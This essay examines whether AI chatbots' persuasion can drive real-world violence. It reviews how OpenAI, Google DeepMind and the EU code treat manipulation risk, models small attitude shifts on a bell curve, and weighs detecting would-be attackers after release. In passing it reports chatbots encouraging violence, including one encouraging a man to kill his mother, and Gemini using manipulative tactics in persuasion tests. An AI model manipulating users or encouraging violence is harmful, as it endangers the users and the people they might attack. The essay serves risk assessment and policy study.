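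The follow-up results were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the AI about it were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But about a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations made no clear difference to conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan.

There is still no good evidence that these conversations change what people do. They seem most likely to help someone like Welch, whose plan made sense only if children were being held in the restaurant. They would probably help less with someone whose hostility came before his belief in the theory, because he could stop believing it and still want to attack the same target. Even Welch would have had to be willing to discuss his belief with a chatbot in the few days before he drove to Washington.

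## How AI developers and regulators assess persuasion risk

Companies must decide whether to release a model before they have evidence from court cases or natural experiments. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they watch for and how serious each has to become before they add safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. Neither company cited evidence about physical violence as its reason.

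### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, rating each from low to critical. Its recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion when the company dropped the category in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

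OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that made the change, covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to the harm.
- Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for the harm.
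- Severe: a plausible scenario is bad enough to meet the definition above.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would keep prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views and keep investigating misuse such as influence operations.

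The Rwandan genocide suggests that the severity criterion is easier to meet than novelty or measurability. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right that hate radio drew about 51,000 additional people into the genocide, persuasion can clearly cause severe enough harm. Whether the harm is new is debatable, since a radio station caused it in 1994, though AI might let someone do the same with far less money and no transmitter. Measurability looks like the biggest problem, because no existing test of persuasion is known to correlate with violence.

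Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that safety experts were split over OpenAI's framework update. Some praised the clearer risk categories, while others criticized the removal of persuasion. Zvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risks.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under a California law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", citing influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. OpenAI has defined tiers of increasing danger for the other risks in the document, but not for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues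 that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

The systemic risks in this document include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The Christchurch shooting, which killed 51 people, would just exceed that threshold. The Buffalo shooting would not, nor would the killings in India, where the 33 deaths were spread over many attacks.

The document mentions murder and assault, but under loss of control, where they refer to a model's own autonomous conduct. A chatbot encouraging a man to kill his mother doesn't fit that description, and it isn't obviously a coordinated campaign either.

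### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind would add a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. They said the addition applied the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

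Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional severe harm. The definition does not specify a number of deaths, and the company describes it as exploratory. The company also argues against very costly measures to prevent theft of such models, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning may hold for an election campaign, but not for a false claim that reaches an angry crowd, as in Hanley.

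In April 2026 the company added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons such as biological agents, and risks from AI research and misaligned models. Manipulation has no lower level, so the framework has no obvious place for a model that contributes to an occasional killing.

The manipulation threshold covers physical injury, at least in principle. The company takes its threat model from El-Sayed and colleagues, who separate process harms from outcome harms. A process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide freely. Outcome harms are the results, including physical harm. The framework focuses on outcomes.

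The tests measure much milder outcomes than violence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people recruited online. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini model that was told to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to sign a petition or donate, much as in the petition experiments.

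Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but it was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were not close to Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no sign that these tactics made it more persuasive. Outside testers also sent it about 75,000 prompts on topics such as radicalization and extremism, and few of its responses were overtly harmful. These results date from November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists a Gemini 4 model.

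Later research by the same company gives a reason not to extend such results to violence. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarizes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The AI's success in one domain did not predict its success in another, and it was least effective on health. Results on investments are a poor guide to results on dietary supplements, so they are presumably an even poorer guide to whether an AI could persuade someone to commit assault. King notes that the company tests dangerous topics such as terrorism separately.

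### The EU code and other developers

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported that members of the European Parliament worried that a draft of the code made tests for disinformation voluntary. Under the final version, providers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

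ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that analyses AI policy, says signatories must write scenarios showing how each risk could arise in the real world, and must also look for other risks, including those to public safety. A provider could therefore assess violence encouraged by a chatbot even if it didn't classify the conversation as manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider itself decides whether a risk is acceptable and must keep adding safeguards until it is.

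The code's safety chapter targets the most capable models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companion apps produced most of the high-risk responses from mainstream systems in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, but many of them probably fall outside that group.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inclusion doesn't show that a company tests for persuasion, since the list also includes the OpenAI framework that dropped it. In outside research, Dukić and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude was the only system that consistently de-escalated conversations while recognizing wider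 routes into radicalization.

### The argument that the risk is small

The case for giving persuasion a low priority has three premises:

1. Short exchanges with a source people have no reason to trust rarely change their important actions.
2. Even when people's beliefs change, almost none of them attack anyone.
3. The few who do attack usually have other motives, so many would have done so anyway.

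Therefore, AI persuasion will cause little violence, and developers should concentrate on greater dangers.

*Risks from AI persuasion* supports the first premise with an argument from evolution. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy ways left to manipulate people. But it also notes that friends and partners probably influence people much more than brief messages do, and that time is the main limit on personal influence. An AI companion has unlimited time, and El-Sayed and colleagues add that it can adjust its approach to each reply and change a person's mind in steps too small to notice. The first premise may therefore hold for advertisements but not for a companion someone talks to every night.

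The second premise is the best supported. In Britain there was about one mast fire for every 250,000 people who came across the 5G rumour. But the conclusion is about the total number of attacks, which also depends on the number of users. At a rate of one attack per million people, there would be 1,000 attacks among a billion users.

The third premise holds in some cases and fails in others. Jaswant Singh Chail already had a crossbow when he started using a chatbot, whereas the villagers at Rainpada had let the same nomads pass for years. Hate radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Germany each accounted for an estimated share of about 10 percent of the violence there, a small but not negligible part.

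So the argument shows that the risk from any one user is tiny, but it doesn't establish how large the total risk is across all users. It is stronger as an argument about priorities. OpenAI warns that a new biological agent could cause millions of deaths, and a company with limited staff could reasonably work on that first.

### The argument from small shifts

People who think the risk is larger can accept that persuasion has small average effects. Their argument runs:

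1. People differ in their disposition to violence, and those above some threshold attack someone.
2. Conversations with AI shift everyone's disposition slightly in the same direction.
3. Far out on a bell curve, even a slight shift greatly increases the number of people above the threshold.
4. AI has so many users that this increase means many additional attacks.

As a hypothetical example, suppose disposition to violence follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and one person in a million is above the threshold for committing an attack. That threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If everyone shifts 0.1 standard deviations towards violence, the number of attackers among a billion users rises from 1,000 to about 1,630.

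The same shift matters less for behaviour that is more common:

| People above the threshold before | After a shift of 0.1 standard deviations | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 54 in 100 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 in 100 | 30 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 48 percent |
| 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 63 percent |

The increase is so large in the last row because the curve falls steeply there. For every person above the threshold, 0.63 people are within 0.1 standard deviations below it, and the shift moves all of them above it.

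A shift of this size is realistic for attitudes. In the first petition experiment, prompts to supply facts raised support by twice as much. If AI instead shifted everyone 0.1 standard deviations away from violence, the rate would fall to about 0.6 in a million, with roughly 390 fewer attackers among a billion users.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The weakest assumption is that everyone shifts equally. The same average shift can occur with very different patterns among the people closest to violence. In the table below, the "most disposed" are people at least 3 standard deviations above the average, or about 1 in 740.

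| Who shifts towards violence | Average shift | Attackers per million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Everyone except the most disposed, by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 (no change) |
| Only the most disposed, by 0.5 | 0.0007 | about 10 |
| Some people towards violence and others away from it, typically by 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

In the second row, an experiment would find a clear effect on the average person, but violence would not increase. In the third, attacks increase tenfold, but a trial would need more than 30 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the average shift. In the petition experiments, the people whose attitudes changed were mostly not the people whose decisions to sign changed, which suggests that both patterns are possible.

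The bell curve is also a guess. It describes many traits well near the average, but nobody has measured disposition to violence at the one-in-a-million extreme. If the number of people declined more gradually towards that extreme, fewer would be just below the threshold. With an exponential distribution of the same standard deviation, a shift of 0.1 would raise the rate only from 1 to 1.1 in a million.

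The third assumption is that one trait determines both attitudes and violence, so that a change in attitude moves a person an equal distance towards an attack. McCauley and Moskalenko's two pyramids contradict this, as do the people who joined militant groups before they held radical ideas. If a shift of 1 standard deviation in attitude moves disposition to violence by only 0.25 standard deviations, an attitude shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises the rate to about 1.1 in a million, and if attitudes have no effect on disposition, the rate doesn't change.

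A fixed threshold is also unrealistic, because a man who would never attack anyone alone may do so in a crowd. We therefore can't use the calculation to estimate how much violence AI will cause. It does show that we can't infer a small risk from a small average effect, and the table shows that the opposite inference is just as unsafe.

### Finding 1,000 attackers among a billion users

If tests before release can't measure this risk, developers could look for dangerous users after release. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else.

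| | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one flagged user in 1,000 is planning an attack, because innocent users are so numerous that even a 0.1 percent error rate wrongly flags a million of them. For half of the flagged users to be real planners, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent user in a million. If the 0.1 percent error rate applies each week, and different innocent users are flagged each time, about 50 million of them would be flagged within a year.

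A law that required companies to report every flagged user would overwhelm the police with false reports. Some people would face a police visit or a psychiatric evaluation because they were writing a thriller. Others might stop mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have calmed them down. Penalizing companies for failing to report attackers, but not for false reports, would encourage them to report too many people.

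Having people review every flagged user, at ten minutes each, would take about 100 full-time staff a year. If the reviewers reported 90 percent of the real planners and 1 percent of the innocent users, police would receive reports on 891 planners and about 10,000 other people. One report in 12 would then be correct, which police might be able to handle. A reporting duty is therefore more workable if it applies after a person has read the conversation.

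The duty also needs a threshold for how serious a plan must be. OpenAI's old threshold was so high that the company did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Dukić and colleagues propose ways to calm users or refer them for support before harm is imminent, with clear rules for reporting the most serious cases. The acceptable error rate depends on the response, because giving a million innocent people a counsellor's number does little harm, but sending armed officers to their homes could get some of them killed.

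### What developers could measure instead

Dukić and colleagues want companies to test systems over long conversations instead of scoring replies one by one. Once a system had adopted a way of responding, it tended to continue that way in later turns. Many replies combined a correction with some agreement, and a user may remember only the agreement. They also recommend benchmarks designed around radicalization, monitoring after release, and more openness about features such as memory. In Britain, they write, standalone chatbots often fall outside the online safety rules, so a regulator may be unable to require these measures.

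Longer tests would come closer to the conversations that Stein-Erik Soelberg published, but they would still measure only what a chatbot writes. To learn how chatbots affect the people of most concern, researchers would have to recruit some who already think violence is justified. Westwood and colleagues put that group at 2.9 percent in the United States, so finding 500 of them would mean screening about 17,000 people, and some of the 500 would be there only because they answered carelessly. An ethics board might allow a study that compared ways of calming them, but not one that tried to make them angrier. Such a study should report how many people moved towards violence as well as the average change, because the average can be zero when some people move towards violence and others move away from it.

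Monitoring after release, which OpenAI prefers, has the advantage that a billion users include the one-in-a-million cases that a trial with 610 people will almost certainly miss. But OpenAI's example of what to monitor is influence operations, which leave different traces from a lonely man's conversations with a companion chatbot. A company could compare several reasonable replies to users who mention a violent plan by assigning the replies at random and recording how often the users mention the plan again. Repeated mentions are far more common than attacks and so easier to measure, though a user who stops mentioning a plan may have either abandoned it or switched to another chatbot.

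King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test manipulation involving deeply held personal beliefs, since people may be more susceptible in those cases. The company also plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents.
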